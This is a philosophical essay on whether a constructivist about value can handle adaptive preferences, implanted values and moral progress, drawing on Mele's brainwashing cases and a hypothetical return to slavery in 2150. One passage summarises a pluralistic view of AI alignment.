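Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they form in a way that bypasses the person's control. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptation threatens autonomy, but doesn't think Elster has explained how it differs from character planning. It can't be enough that adaptation is unconscious, because people don't plan to get hungry or sleepy either. Elster also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas people who plan their characters are guided by their preferences about what to want. Against this, Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose wish to be obedient unconsciously suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. This would count as character planning on Elster's test, even if she wants to be obedient only because her society offers so little to independent women.

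Colburn proposes that a preference lacks independence if its explanation has to stay hidden from the person, meaning it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it. The fox can't believe he is rejecting the grapes for their taste while knowing he is rejecting them because they are out of reach. This test gives a sensible answer about Tom, who knows why he lost interest in climbing. Joan's preference may fail the test if she believes that she defers to her husband's better judgement but really does so because she had nowhere else to go. But once she found this out, she might easily give other reasons for going on as before. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with preferences people form in this way. That seems right about a preference that would survive the discovery of its explanation. Korsgaard's condition already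 excludes any preference that wouldn't.

Nussbaum and Serene Khader look at what the person prefers. Nussbaum lists capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including bodily health, education and some control over one's surroundings, and she distrusts preferences that make people content to go without them. Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would expect them to give up in better conditions. These views let us distinguish among Joan's preferences. Having no say over money is probably bad for her, but many people flourish with little free time.

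They are riskier when applied to Tom. Nussbaum's list includes being able to move freely from place to place, and a reader might hastily conclude that Tom is deluded about his life without asking whether the buildings he uses have ramps. Elizabeth Barnes argues that explaining away what disabled people say about their lives as adaptation assumes that disability is bad for them, which is what they deny.

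A constructivist will also want to know where the standard of flourishing comes from. Nussbaum and Khader both hope for one that people from very different cultures could accept. But narrow options may have affected what those people accept, and a constructivist can't appeal to a standard that is correct regardless of what anyone accepts.

Counterfactual accounts are meant to avoid this by appealing to what the person would endorse if she had better options. If Joan would stop wanting to defer once she had her own income and some friends whose husbands shared the decisions, that counts against her present preference. But it isn't obvious what Tom's better options are. If they include working legs, he would probably go back to climbing and dread the life he has now. Yet people who can walk have adapted to walking, just as Tom has adapted to his wheelchair, and Joan would adapt to her new friends.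 Unless we already know which options are better, we have no reason to let one set of adapted wants overrule another.

Rosa Terlazzo's work on transformative experiences suggests a better way to think about Tom. She argues that what a person has adapted to can become better for her than the alternatives, even if a different path would have been better for her earlier self. Tom had good reason to check his ropes at nineteen, but it doesn't follow that at forty he is wrong to think his life is good, or that he must want his legs back to be thinking clearly.

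### Taking people at their word

Bruckner has also defended adaptive preferences more generally. People's tastes in food, work and company depend heavily on what was available to them, and if this disqualified a preference, few would be left. He thinks that preferring something ordinarily gives us some reason to pursue it, and that an adaptive preference does so too if the person would endorse it on reflection. Lena's preference for midwifery would pass this test if she would endorse it on reflection, however she came to it. Bruckner admits that he hasn't said exactly what the reflection must be like. People can reflect and still endorse a confused preference, and he agrees with critics that requiring full information is too demanding.

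Bruckner treats Tom with proper respect, but his view may be too generous in other cases. Srinivasan's Radha, who believes that she deserves her husband's beatings, might endorse staying with him even after reflecting as much as she can. Bruckner could say that she has some reason to stay but much stronger reasons to leave. He would then have the same problem as Street, because he would need to find those stronger reasons in Radha's own outlook.

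The main practical reason to accept what people say about their own lives is the danger of paternalism. If officials may ignore Joan's opinions because her circumstances explain them, nothing she says can change their minds, since they can explain any objection the same way. The people they ignore will mostly be poor, female or disabled. Sen himself warns against seeing women as patients instead of agents, and thinks that women's political action may be especially important in correcting how others see their needs.

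Khader tries to reduce this danger by treating a suspected adaptive preference as a reason to talk to the person. For example, a woman might serve her husband and sons first and eat whatever they leave. She may want more food very much but need her sons' goodwill, because nobody else will support her when she is old. An aid worker might mistakenly suppose that she thinks she deserves less food, when she has chosen the best option available to her and there may be nothing wrong with her values. A pension might help her more than being taught self-respect. Even when someone seems to have accepted her own deprivation, Khader wants her to take part in deciding what should change.

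Terlazzo looks at the options people had when they formed their preferences, rather than at what they prefer. On this approach, a council can say that Joan had too few decent alternatives in her town without telling her that her marriage is bad. It can pay for a nursery and job training, which Joan is free not to use. It can also put in ramps for Tom without first persuading him that he is miserable.

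These are good policies whatever one's metaethics, and a constructivist can support them without saying that Joan is mistaken. So they do little to justify setting aside a value that its holder stably endorses.

### If Joan doesn't change her mind

Suppose conditions in the town improve. Joan gets an income, her friends' marriages are more equal than hers, and she could afford to leave. Ten years later she still defers to her husband and approves of doing so. Narrow options may have given her this preference, but they no longer explain why she keeps it. Khader's definition wouldn't apply, since the preference has survived the better conditions in which we expected her to give it up. A critic can still object to what Joan prefers. If she believes women's wishes count for less, Korsgaard can say that she undervalues her own humanity. A Humean, however, has the same difficulty with her as with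 Radha.

Work on adaptive preferences gives good reason not to treat people's acceptance of narrow options as a justification for keeping those options narrow. It also gives reason to doubt that their endorsement is stable, at least until they have compared those options with something better. It doesn't show that a value is mistaken if its holder keeps it after the comparison.

A constructivist could count an endorsement as stable only if it would survive the person's having better options. But imagining an option is different from living with it. The commissioner could tell Amos what a field yields and what it costs to drain, and Amos might still not want one. After five harvests of his own, he might be unable to imagine giving up the field. By then he would have a smallholder's wants, and it would be as hard to say whether the earlier or the later Amos should judge the other as it was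 with the teacher who moved to the island.

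## Implanted values and whether a person's history matters

Amos got a smallholder's wants by farming, and nobody implanted them in him. Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, also consider people whose values somebody else implanted. Many of these philosophers conclude that autonomy has a historical condition, meaning that a value must have the right kind of causal past to count as the person's own. A constructivist might hope to use this condition too. The reflection procedure R takes only a person's values as input, so if some of those values aren't really hers, perhaps R should exclude them.

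### Endorsement without a history

Harry Frankfurt thinks a person's past doesn't matter. He was writing about free will and responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) counts his model among the most influential accounts of what makes a desire authentically someone's own. In 1971 he pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a drug is a first-order desire, and wanting that desire to move you to act is a second-order volition.

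*Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) discusses Frankfurt's main examples, three addicts who will all take the drug whatever they think about it. The first hates his craving, so when he gives in he can truthfully say he acted against his will. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The third is glad to be an addict. He couldn't stop if he tried, but he has made the craving his own by endorsing it, and Frankfurt holds him responsible for taking the drug.

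On Frankfurt's structural view, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how his desires fit together now. Ownership is like weight, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "snapshot" property, in that neither depends on history. Frankfurt doesn't think people create their own characters, but he thinks they can take responsibility for what they find in themselves, wherever it came from. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits with the rest of his mind, Frankfurt writes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*).

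Gary Watson asked why second-order desires should have any special authority, since a person might find himself with those too. Requiring a third-order desire to endorse them would only move the question up a level. Frankfurt eventually answered that the series can stop once a person is satisfied, meaning he has no interest in changing anything. Rostbøll objects that this comes close to describing the wanton, and that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied. Either thinking about his life or being heavily sedated could leave a person with no interest in changing.

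### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from 1995, makes the same complaint more vivid. Talbert (2009) retells it in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. Ann is a very productive philosopher who developed her devotion to work by her own efforts. Her colleague Beth produces less. Their dean wishes Beth were more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth all of Ann's values overnight. When Beth reflects the next day, she finds that everything she values supports a life of philosophy, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly. Mele thinks that Beth's self-government is a sham, and that the dean and his helpers have taken over the direction of her life.

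The argument against Frankfurt runs:

1. After that night, Beth is like Ann in every present psychological respect that matters to self-government.
2. If self-government depends only on a person's present psychology, then Beth governs herself if Ann does.
3. Ann governs herself.
4. Beth doesn't.
5. Therefore, self-government doesn't depend only on a person's present psychology.

One could resist the first step by looking for a present difference between the two women. Matheson's (2018) *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* describes Larry, who goes to a stage hypnotist to lose his fear of clowns and leaves with a plan to rob a bank. Matheson agrees that the plan isn't Larry's own, but thinks this is because it doesn't cohere with the rest of his psychology. Nobody who knew Larry's mind could give an intelligible explanation of why he robbed the bank. This account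 explains well what is wrong with a single isolated implant, but it is much less helpful with Beth, because her new values support one another just as well as Ann's do.

Frankfurt rejects the fourth step, and Talbert defends him. Beth's values explain her actions by informing her judgements, as anybody's values do. If she sabotages Ann's research to get ahead, Ann will reasonably resent it, because a calm and reflective colleague has treated her with contempt. It would be odd to tell Ann to regard the injury as she would an attack by a wild animal.

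Talbert is persuasive about blame, but Ann could resent what Beth did and still think that the dean, not Beth, decided what Beth would devote her life to. Most people who hear the story probably think something like this, which raises the question of what condition would justify it.

### Two historical conditions

Mele's condition, which Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, quotes, is roughly that a value isn't authentically a person's own if:

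- she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her principles; and
- as a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it.

On Mele's account, Beth's devotion to philosophy is not autonomous because she cannot stop caring about philosophy and did not come to care about it through her own efforts. Ann may be just as unable to stop, but her devotion did come from her own efforts. If Beth could easily drop her new values, Mele would not count them against her autonomy, presumably because keeping them would then be partly up to her.

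In 1991 John Christman proposed that a person's value is autonomous if she approved, or would have approved, of the way it developed, and if this approval doesn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. By 2007 his test was whether she would feel alienated from the value itself after reflecting on how she came to hold it. This is close to Korsgaard's condition that a commitment must survive our learning its true explanation.

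Any condition of this kind has to allow ordinary education. A teacher gets six-year-olds to take turns long before they can judge whether taking turns is fair, but they can ask why and see what happens when somebody pushes in, so she is working with the capacities they have. A school that trains its pupils never to question what it teaches is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) suggests that such a pupil's "programmers" would be governing her. Mele's condition can explain this, but Christman's has more difficulty doing so, because a loyal former pupil may learn exactly how the school trained her and feel proud of it. Christman would have to show that the school had damaged the judgement she uses to approve of her training.

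The conditions also differ on religious conversion. Suppose a man goes to bed an atheist and wakes up devoted to God, with no idea why. If he can't give up his faith, Mele's condition implies that it isn't his own. But if he calls it grace and feels that he is himself for the first time, he passes Christman's test. A convert who spends a year reading and arguing before he makes up his mind passes both.

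The two versions of Christman's view have different implications for propaganda. The daughter who kept nursing her father after she found out about the government's novels fails the 1991 test, because she was furious about the campaign and so didn't approve of how her value developed. But she passes the 2007 test, because she didn't feel alienated from the value. It isn't clear what Mele's condition implies about her, since novels work on a reader's sympathy and imagination, and this could either bypass her capacities for control or exercise them.

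Suppose a woman who can't bear to do anything badly asks a therapist to help her care less. The treatment works mostly by repetition, so in one sense it bypasses her judgement. But she asked for it, and Mele's current condition on responsibility covers only manipulation without consent. If a hospital had treated her without asking, and she could no longer return to her old standards, Mele's 1995 condition, unlike Christman's, would probably imply that her more relaxed attitude wasn't her own, even if she remained grateful for the treatment.

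Christman seems right about the grateful patient and Mele about the loyal pupil, so neither condition captures everything people care about in these cases. Mele's condition also depends heavily on what counts as "bypassing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is very hard to separate influences that undermine autonomy from those that don't without relying on the idea of autonomy itself. Constructivists had a similar problem when they tried to exclude manipulation from R.

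A good history isn't enough for autonomy either. Another of Mele's characters, Alice, studies addiction and deliberately makes herself a heroin addict for her research. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous but finds she can't stop wanting heroin. Weimer agrees with Mele that Alice developed the desire autonomously but no longer keeps it autonomously.

### People without a past

Mele himself raised a problem for theories that require people to have formed their values in some approved way. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with an adult's beliefs, desires and values, and who can drop any of these values at will. Mele thinks that if she is possible, she could be responsible for what she does in her first moment, even though she has no past. He isn't sure that she is possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of thought, a being with her origins would at first have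 no thoughts.

Mele therefore requires only that people lack a certain kind of past. His current condition concerns someone who was responsible for her long-standing values, which ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing. If manipulators suddenly reverse those values without her consent, and nothing left of them enables her to resist, she isn't responsible for then doing that thing. Athena meets Mele's requirement because she has no past.

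This resolves Athena's case but makes Beth's more puzzling. Suppose somebody creates an instant copy of Ann on the night the brainwashers work on Beth. In the morning the copy and Beth have the same values, and neither had any say in them. Mele is undecided whether such copies are responsible for what they do. But if the copy governs herself and Beth doesn't, the difference must be that Beth used to have other values and lost them. That loss is an excellent reason to say the dean wronged Beth, but a weaker reason to deny that the woman she is now governs herself.

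Alternatively, the dean's involvement may be what matters. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) describes a family of views on which manipulation affects freedom and responsibility because it subjects a person to another agent's will. On such a view, Beth might govern herself if a bolt of lightning had given her the same values instead. Mele's 1995 condition, by contrast, applies equally to both cases.

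Ordinary people didn't choose their first values any more than Beth chose her new ones. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) argues that if people couldn't act freely from a character they had no control over, nobody could ever become free. Cyr discusses a Greg Egan story about a man with brain damage who receives a neural network based on the brains of four thousand dead men. The network makes him love nearly everything until he learns to adjust his tastes. He worries that his choices aren't really his, but then reflects that everyone has to make a life out of what their ancestors left them.

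Mele replies with the example of Mickey, a kind little boy just old enough to be responsible for what he does. Manipulators give him a nasty child's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, even though he wasn't responsible for his original values. Mele points out that Mickey had already learned from the results of his behaviour, so his kindness was partly his own work. That seems right, but it makes ownership of values a matter of degree, and plenty of adults have done little more than Mickey to form theirs.

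Christman's condition also has a problem. Weimer observes that how a person would react to the history of her values depends on her present mind, which brainwashers can alter. If they make Beth stop caring where her values came from, she will read the dean's letters to the brainwashers and go back to work untroubled.

This trick doesn't work against Mele's condition, because the condition doesn't depend on what Beth thinks. But it may then imply that her values won't be her own for the rest of her life. Talbert finds it implausible that ten years could pass without her doing anything that deserves praise or blame. If her values become hers with time, we need to know what has changed, since she has spent those ten years judging everything by values that the dean chose.

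### "Not her own" and "not correct"

Even if Beth's devotion to philosophy isn't her own, it doesn't follow that she is wrong to spend her life on it.

Even by a Humean's standards, whether an attitude is a person's own doesn't settle whether it is correct. Ruth, the widow with failing sight, had a rule against accepting help. The rule was her own, but it was mistaken because it conflicted with her deeper love of the farmhouse. Now suppose that her neighbour secretly gives her a pill that makes her permanently happy to accept lifts. By Mele's condition, her new attitude isn't her own. It is still correct, because it lets her stay in the house and see her grandson, both of which her other values support.

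Realists can make the same point with an example from Mele's article, in which manipulators make a little rascal named Mike kind overnight. Mike may deserve no credit for his kindness, but there is nothing wrong with being kind.

To conclude that Beth is mistaken, a Humean constructivist would need an argument like this:

1. Beth's new values aren't her own.
2. Only values that are a person's own help to determine what she has reason to do.
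3. None of the values that are Beth's own supports devoting her life to philosophy.
4. Therefore, she is mistaken in thinking that she has reason to do so.

Street rejects the second premise because she doesn't think it matters how people came by their values. Her rule that the deeper of two conflicting values takes priority is structural, like Frankfurt's view, meaning that it depends only on how a person's current values relate to each other. Once Ann's values have been implanted in Beth overnight, they are the deepest values Beth has, so the rule favors them. To deny that they are Beth's own, the Humean would have to make ownership depend on history.

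That change seems hard to justify. The idea of valuing doesn't justify it, since Beth seems to value philosophy as much as anyone can. Talbert considers the view that manipulation can't produce real values, but points out that defenders of historical conditions don't usually hold it. They claim that Beth's values are real but aren't hers in the relevant way. The Humean could appeal to a moral principle about respecting people's control over their own minds. But if Beth's values don't support this principle, he is relying on a moral truth that holds whatever she thinks.

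The third premise may fail as well. If Beth has always wanted to be good at something difficult, and the brainwashers left that desire alone, it may support her new life. If they changed all her values, the second premise implies that she no longer has reason to do anything, even to keep a promise she made to a student yesterday. The Humean could avoid this by basing her reasons on the values she used to have, but would then face the same difficulty as with the teacher who moved to the island.

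He can avoid the second premise if Beth herself objects to how she got her values. Many people have attitudes of this kind. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls them "preference-change preferences". What the dean did then counts against her devotion to philosophy from her own point of view, but only as much as she cares about it. She might be furious with the dean, think hard about going back to her old life, and decide that she would rather finish her book.

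## Whether a constructivist can tell moral progress from mere change

By the time Beth finishes her book, she may think the night of the brainwashing was the best thing that ever happened to her. This would not be surprising, because she would be judging the change by the values it gave her. Whole societies are in a similar position. John Newton captained slave ships and, though deeply religious, felt no scruples about it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Nearly everyone now shares his later view and thinks abolition was moral progress, but they are judging it by values that the abolitionists spread. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that people learned something here "without begging the question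 in favor of our current beliefs".

The question is especially awkward for constructivists:

1. The correct values for people in any period are those that survive reflection from their standpoint.
2. Suppose that a society's values change, and that the old and the new values each survive reflection in their own period.
3. People who hold the new values will then be right, from their standpoint, to call the change an improvement.
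4. People who held the old values would have been right, from theirs, to call it a decline.
5. No fact independent of both standpoints settles which of them is right.
6. Therefore, to call a change progress is only to say that it led to one's own values.

We can call this the self-congratulation problem. Some values do seem to depend on the standards of their time. *Not a Good Fix* (Klenk and van de Poel 2023) mentions the Junkers G.38, an airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury in the 1930s. It was an excellent aircraft then but would be a poor one now, because modern passengers wouldn't put up with the noise. We don't have to decide whether its first passengers were wrong to like it. But few people would say that slavery was excellent by the standards of 1750 and is merely unsuitable today.

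A criterion of progress is of little use if whatever happened last satisfies it, so we should also test it on a change in the opposite direction. Suppose that in 2150, after years of hunger and unemployment, a country that abolished slavery long ago lets people sell themselves. A buyer must feed, house and nurse his slaves for life. In return he owns their labour and their children, and may sell either. Nobody forces anyone to sell themselves. A century later, a third of the population is enslaved. Most of the slaves approve, and say that they would hate the worry of finding work and paying rent. Schoolchildren learn that the abolitionists were kind people who confused dependence with degradation. Owners and slaves have thought about the arrangement, and more reflection of the same kind wouldn't change their minds.

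The real history also went in both directions. Europeans reintroduced slavery in the New World before they abolished it there, and Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, points out that anyone who sees only "mere change" in ethics must treat those two events alike. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how Protestants long accepted slavery as a tolerable evil, until that consensus broke down and some attacked slavery ever more forcefully while others defended it ever more idealistically.

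### Progress as getting closer to the truth

Realists have a simple answer. They hold that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, so abolition brought people closer to the truth and the return of slavery took them further away.

This account explains what progress is, but it doesn't help anyone recognise it. A realist born in 2230 could use it to say that her country got closer to the truth when it gave up its prejudice against slavery. Realists therefore have a self-congratulation problem too, though theirs is about how we know which changes were progress. Constructivists also have to explain what there is to know.

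Kitcher doubts that the truth about slavery played any part in ending it. He discusses John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of a slave woman. Woolman wrote it but felt uneasy. He made up his mind to oppose slavery only after he had thought the matter over for weeks and months, discussed his doubts with other Quakers and argued with slavery's defenders. Kitcher contrasts this with Röntgen, who discovered X-rays because he saw a screen glow. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries did what he did and felt nothing, and nobody can point to anything that registered on him and not on them. (Kitcher makes the same complaint about constructivists, since there is no sign that Woolman ever tested a maxim with the categorical imperative.)

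The historian Christopher Brown gives a further reason for doubt. He argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was contingent. People questioned slavery in many civilisations, and slaves periodically attacked it, but a lasting campaign against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If any careful person could discover that slavery was wrong, one might expect several such campaigns.

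A realist can accept most of this. Juries often reach the truth through long discussion with no flash of insight, and people with a strong interest in not seeing something may fail to see it for centuries. So the history doesn't refute realism, but it makes it hard to infer from people's eventual agreement about slavery that they were tracking a moral truth.

### Whether constructivists owe an account

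Arruda (2016) argues in *The Varieties of Moral Improvement* that constructivists can't leave moral progress to the realists. On Arruda's minimal definition, moral progress means that people have the opportunity to learn the moral facts and act on them, whether or not those facts depend on our minds. Constructivists have to add that people can come to be moved by the right kind of moral judgement, because they think moral truth comes from agents. They must therefore explain how people could become better moral agents, which Arruda thinks is at least as pressing for them as for realists.

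She compares Street, Korsgaard and Carla Bagnoli, and concludes that only Bagnoli's constructivism can fully account for progress. As before, Street's theory can't say that Alex, the former Klansman, became a better judge of how to treat people if he was already coherent and well informed. Korsgaard can say that a slaveholder improves when he comes to value humanity in his slaves, if her argument about humanity works. But that argument explains why he ought to value it better than it explains how a man brought up to own people could come to be persuaded by it.

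On Bagnoli's view, feelings such as respect are part of practical reasoning and don't merely help people act on its conclusions. Reasoners must also be able to justify those conclusions to one another. Suppose a slaveholder is arguing with one of his slaves about a whipping and finds that he wants the man to agree with him. He has begun to treat the slave as someone he owes a justification, and on this view he has become better at reasoning. This is a believable account of moral improvement. But it counts against the return to slavery only if owners can't justify the arrangement to their slaves, and in 2250 they seem to do so every day.

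O'Neill applies the idea of improvement to reason itself. She thinks principles of reasoning get their authority from surviving free and critical debate, and that people have only gradually developed the tolerance and mutual recognition such debate requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, reason therefore "has a history". Abolition is part of that history because it brought millions of people into the debate. The return to slavery reverses that gain by making a third of the population answerable to owners who needn't listen to them.

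O'Neill admits that this defence of reason is circular, since we can only examine the standards of reasoning by reasoning. That is probably true of every defence of reason. It seems more troubling that moral truth may also change if the standards develop. O'Neill must then say either that an Athenian who bought a slave in 400 BC violated a standard nobody had yet worked out, which sounds like realism, or that he did nothing wrong.

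### Solving problems that people already had

Kitcher thinks we should explain moral progress first and moral truth afterwards. He regards ethics as a social technology that small bands of early humans invented to deal with what he calls altruism failures, in which one member of a group ignores what another plainly wants. These failures caused constant quarrels, so people made rules about sharing food and not starting fights. Each solution created new problems, just as cars created a need for traffic lights. Engineers can tell that transport has improved without knowing what a perfect transport system would be, and Kitcher thinks we can judge ethical change in the same way. On his account, a moral statement is true if the corresponding rule would survive any number of further improvements.

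Abolition does well on this test. Slaves wanted to keep their wages and their children, and owners ignored these wishes. The owners denied that this was a failure of altruism, but the slaves readily recognised it as one. Kitcher thinks that a long and badly distorted conversation, which Woolman helped to start, eventually brought others to agree with the slaves.

Unfortunately, the return to slavery does quite well too. The free country of 2150 regarded hunger as a serious problem, and slavery solved it. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson recalls that American slaveholders argued along these lines, claiming that slaves were better off than northern workers because an owner wouldn't throw them out when the price of cotton fell.

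Kitcher can reply that the return solves one problem by creating another, altruism failure, as when an owner sells a slave's daughter to a distant town. When a change serves some functions of ethics and harms others, Kitcher thinks people have to deliberate about the whole package rather than accept it for any gain or reject it for any loss. He admits that this requires a moral view as well as a theory of progress.

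But suppose the slaves of 2250 have learned not to mind such sales. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, objects that Kitcher sometimes describes the original function of ethics as remedying altruism failures because of the trouble they cause, and sometimes as remedying them regardless. If only the trouble matters, a slave society at peace with itself has nothing to remedy. If the failures matter in themselves, Kitcher has to explain how a device for keeping the peace acquired this higher purpose. Even then, it isn't obvious that an owner fails in altruism when he gives contented slaves what they say they want.

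Other critics suspect that Kitcher still relies on moral truth. The review of *The Ethical Project* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether replacing moral truth with the fulfilment of functions involves "a sleight of hand", and Rottschaefer (2012) argues that Kitcher's account implicitly requires moral realism. The case of the contented slaves supports their suspicion, because anyone who still thinks the return was a disaster must be judging it by something other than how well it solved people's problems.

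### Explaining the other side's mistakes

Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre propose comparing two outlooks by looking at the move from one to the other. In Taylor's example, a man walks into a room, sees something very surprising, rubs his eyes and looks again. He can check the second look only with his own eyes, but he trusts it more because he knows that it corrected for a fault in the first. MacIntyre applies a similar idea to traditions of thought. A tradition may run into problems that it can't solve by its own standards. In his view, a rival is superior if it can solve them and explain why the older tradition got stuck, and the older tradition can't do the same for the rival.

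The slaveholders' outlook had this kind of difficulty. They said their slaves were content, but the slaves kept running away. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that runaways suffered from a mental illness, which he named drapetomania. Abolitionists had a much better explanation of the escapes, and they could also explain why owners thought their slaves were content. Owners profited from this belief, and slaves who complained risked a beating. Owners could call the abolitionists sentimental, but that didn't explain why those who had escaped were so unwilling to go back.

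The people of 2250 can explain away their ancestors' view in the same way. They say their ancestors had learned to be ashamed of depending on others, and so let children go hungry for the sake of a word. The ancestors admitted that hunger was a problem and hadn't solved it. They would reply that their descendants approve of slavery only because they grew up with it.

Some of this dispute depends on ordinary facts, though. The return looks like a solution only when compared with letting people starve. If the country could have paid for food and housing by taxing people rich enough to buy slaves, its citizens were wrong to think they had to choose between hunger and ownership. A historian in 2250 could discover this without any moral theory, and it might make her less confident in the system. The two explanations are equally good only if we stipulate that the country had no alternative, or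 that people have since come to value slavery for itself.

### Who takes part in the change

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson argues that we have reason to count a change as progress if learning or discovery produced it. She says people can discover better norms by reducing bias or by trying out different ways of living.

Anderson doesn't trust careful thought to correct moral biases by itself. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the most enlightened men of the eighteenth century, held that slavery violated the slaves' rights, but he wanted most of them to wait decades for their freedom so that the economy wouldn't collapse and their owners wouldn't lose their fortunes. Yet he wanted women to have equality at once. Anderson thinks that bias explains the difference, and that people correct such biases mostly by what she calls contention, which includes protest, litigation,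 boycotts and revolt as well as argument. Slaves engaged in contention when they broke tools or walked off plantations, because this showed that they didn't accept the rules.

Anderson's best evidence is the direction in which people moved. Slaves steadily escaped to the North, but no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. This evidence doesn't depend on any theory of value, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that slaves were better off. After emancipation, people in Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and elsewhere tried various kinds of free labour. *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help to design and interpret them, and that freed people's disputes over their terms of work helped to shape what others understood by freedom.

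Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, similarly propose that we should have more confidence in judgements of progress when the people making them are well informed about what happens under the norms in question, know of alternatives, don't exclude anyone's point of view, and guard against predictable biases. Great inequality undermines these conditions. They retell Tocqueville's story of an affectionate French grandmother of the old regime. She writes to her daughter that the authorities have broken a local tax protester on the wheel, and she approves because it will teach people not to throw stones into their governors' gardens. Discrimination can also produce evidence for itself. If the law keeps a group out of school, its members will have few chances to show what they can do, and everyone else will find their existing low opinion of the group confirmed.

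This test separates the two changes better than the others do. Abolition let the people who knew most about slavery say what they thought of it, and the return of slavery took that freedom away. Some of the people who first sold themselves may have known what they were doing, but their children had no say, and anyone who complains in 2250 has to complain to an owner who can sell her. To get a verdict they could trust, the owners would have to let their slaves leave, earn a living and argue with them as equals for a few years, and then see how many came back. But a person who can leave whenever she likes isn't a slave, so slaves can't approve of slavery under conditions that would make their approval count for much.

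An owner might object that Buchanan and Powell have chosen a test that favors their own conclusion, since they say the best conditions for judging human rights are those in which people already enjoy them to a sufficient degree. He could say that the best place to judge slavery is a settled slave society, where restless ambitions don't confuse people. But a free woman can say that she would rather have an owner, as some did in 2150, while a slave who would rather be free may not dare to say so. Equality lets people report either preference, which is a reason to favor it that doesn't assume what they will report.

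Buchanan and Powell also distinguish moral progress from other changes for the better. If a blight had wiped out cotton and slavery had collapsed with it, the world would have been better, but nobody would have become wiser. They count a change as moral progress in the strong sense only if people improved or exercised their moral capacities. Woolman and the runaways plainly did. The return began because people were hungry, and the approval came later.

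### A bigger quilt

Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist, gave up the idea that progress brings people closer to anything. He compared progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep". On this view, people make progress when they find ways for more kinds of people to live together, even if they don't end up with the same values.

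In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take the quilt as their model for how AI systems should behave. They argue that much work on aligning AI with human values assumes what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from coercion would eventually agree on one set of values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. Without the axiom, it makes little sense to ask which values everyone would finally share, so they want designers to ask how people who will go on disagreeing can live together. Their AI systems would follow the norms of their community and situation. Communities could adapt the systems, and no single authority would govern them.

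Their evidence is that many disagreements persist when people get more education, information and time to think. This doesn't show what would happen in ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. But those who expect convergence haven't observed it either, so constructivists who expect it need an argument. Korsgaard has one, at least about valuing humanity, while Street never expected people to converge.

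Agreement is also a poor sign of progress. The country of 2250 agrees about slavery far more than the United States did in 1850. Sodoma writes in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life* that the belief that progress must make everyone alike has done harm, as the history of colonialism shows. Sodoma favours accounts like Kitcher's, on which societies can each improve without becoming more similar.

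The trouble with the quilt metaphor is that slaves and owners can live together too. Leibo and colleagues observe that people may follow a society's rules out of coercion, self-interest or habit, as well as because they think the rules legitimate, and that a society can function when many of its members only act as if they agreed. They deny that this means "anything goes", because pluralistic societies depend on procedural norms and on condemning certain extreme acts. But they regard those norms as historically contingent, and the people of 2250 have dropped the norm against slavery. Rorty would presumably say that the return of slavery meant that fewer people's needs counted. If asked why it is better for more people's needs to count, he would decline to give a deeper reason, since he didn't believe there was one, and would cheerfully admit that he was praising his own side.

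### What a Humean can say about the return

A Humean constructivist can use any test that relies only on people's own values and the facts. She can say that abolition was progress from the standpoint of nearly every slave, and slaves were a substantial part of the society that changed. She can also say it was progress from the standpoint of owners who cared whether their slaves were content and wrongly believed that they were. Anderson's methods are useful to her because people's reasons depend on what they value, and an owner who wants to know what his slaves value will learn more from those who ran away than from those who are afraid of him.

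But an owner may know all this and care only about his profits. For the Humean, a change is progress only from somebody's standpoint, and from his, abolition was simply a loss. She can add that he was outnumbered, but she can't say that he failed to see something.

She can say even less about 2250. She will suspect that the slaves' approval is shallower than it looks, and the conditions in which they give it justify the suspicion. But if it would survive freedom and a fair hearing, she has to accept that slavery suits them. She can still condemn the return by her own values, and if she had been alive in 2150 she would have had excellent reason to vote against it. David Owen (*Public Reason*, 2023) thinks that approving of an action in retrospect isn't enough to vindicate it. Iago may be delighted with what he did to Othello, but nobody has reason to recognise the values by which he approves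 of it. Owen requires values that people in any period could see as worth having. A Humean can't adopt this requirement, because she doesn't think there need be any values that everyone has reason to recognise.

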